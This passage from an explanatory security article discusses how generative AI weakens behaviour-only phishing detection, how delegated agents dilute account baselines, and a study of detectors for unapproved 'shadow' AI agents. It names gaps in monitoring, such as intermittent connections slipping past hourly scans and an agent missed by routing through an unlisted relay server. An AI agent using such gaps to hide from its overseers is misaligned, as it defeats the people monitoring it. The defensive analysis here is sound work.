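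Attackers benefit from the same tools. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a campaign in which someone contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company, each from a different account and about a different property. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. The senders had no history with the company, and no two messages were the same, so a baseline or a text filter had nothing to match. Proofpoint concludes that behaviour is a weakening signal and that detectors should look at a message's purpose. Proofpoint sells a product that does this, and the article doesn't measure how much worse behavioural detectors have become.

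Delegating work to agents changes the records in a different way. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, argues that agents need their own baselines because they may legitimately work at 3 a.m. or contact dozens of services within seconds. Exabeam has an interest in this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports it.

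Suppose one in 1,000 of the finance manager's requests arrives between 3 and 4 a.m., so a request in that hour adds about 10 bits to the surprise score. The manager then lets an agent use the same account. If the agent makes half of the account's requests and works evenly around the clock, a request in that hour adds only 5.6 bits, even if a thief sends it. If the agent also makes the account ten times as active, the moving average of activity eventually adapts, and activity could then reach nearly 30 times the manager's old level without an alarm.

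Giving each agent its own account keeps its activity from being mixed with a person's, provided the records also show whom the agent is working for. The agent's baseline would still need checking more often than a person's, because switching to a new model could change the behaviour of every agent in the company on the same day.

### Agents the company doesn't know about

Separate accounts help only with agents the company has approved. In November 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI* tested whether software could find unapproved agents. The experiment used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads on one workstation. Three of these workloads were behavioural twins, identical to agents except for the service they contacted.

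Two rules flagged programs based only on behaviour, namely keeping an encrypted web connection open and running commands. One caught 9 of the 12 agents and the other caught 10. Both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, so about 30% of their flags were wrong. A third detector also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught all 12 agents in most of its five runs.

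That result makes the detector look better than it is, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests. They also scanned within seconds of starting each agent, whereas the detector would normally scan once an hour. When they scanned an agent with an intermittent connection at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay server.

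So the accounts-payable agent can't tell from the timing and pattern of the manager's requests whether an approved assistant, an unapproved one or an ordinary script sent them. The company needs a list of known tools to identify the software, and that list also goes out of date. An earlier version of the detector reported traces of a GitHub agent that wasn't installed on the workstation, because the code editor VS Code had started using the same folder.
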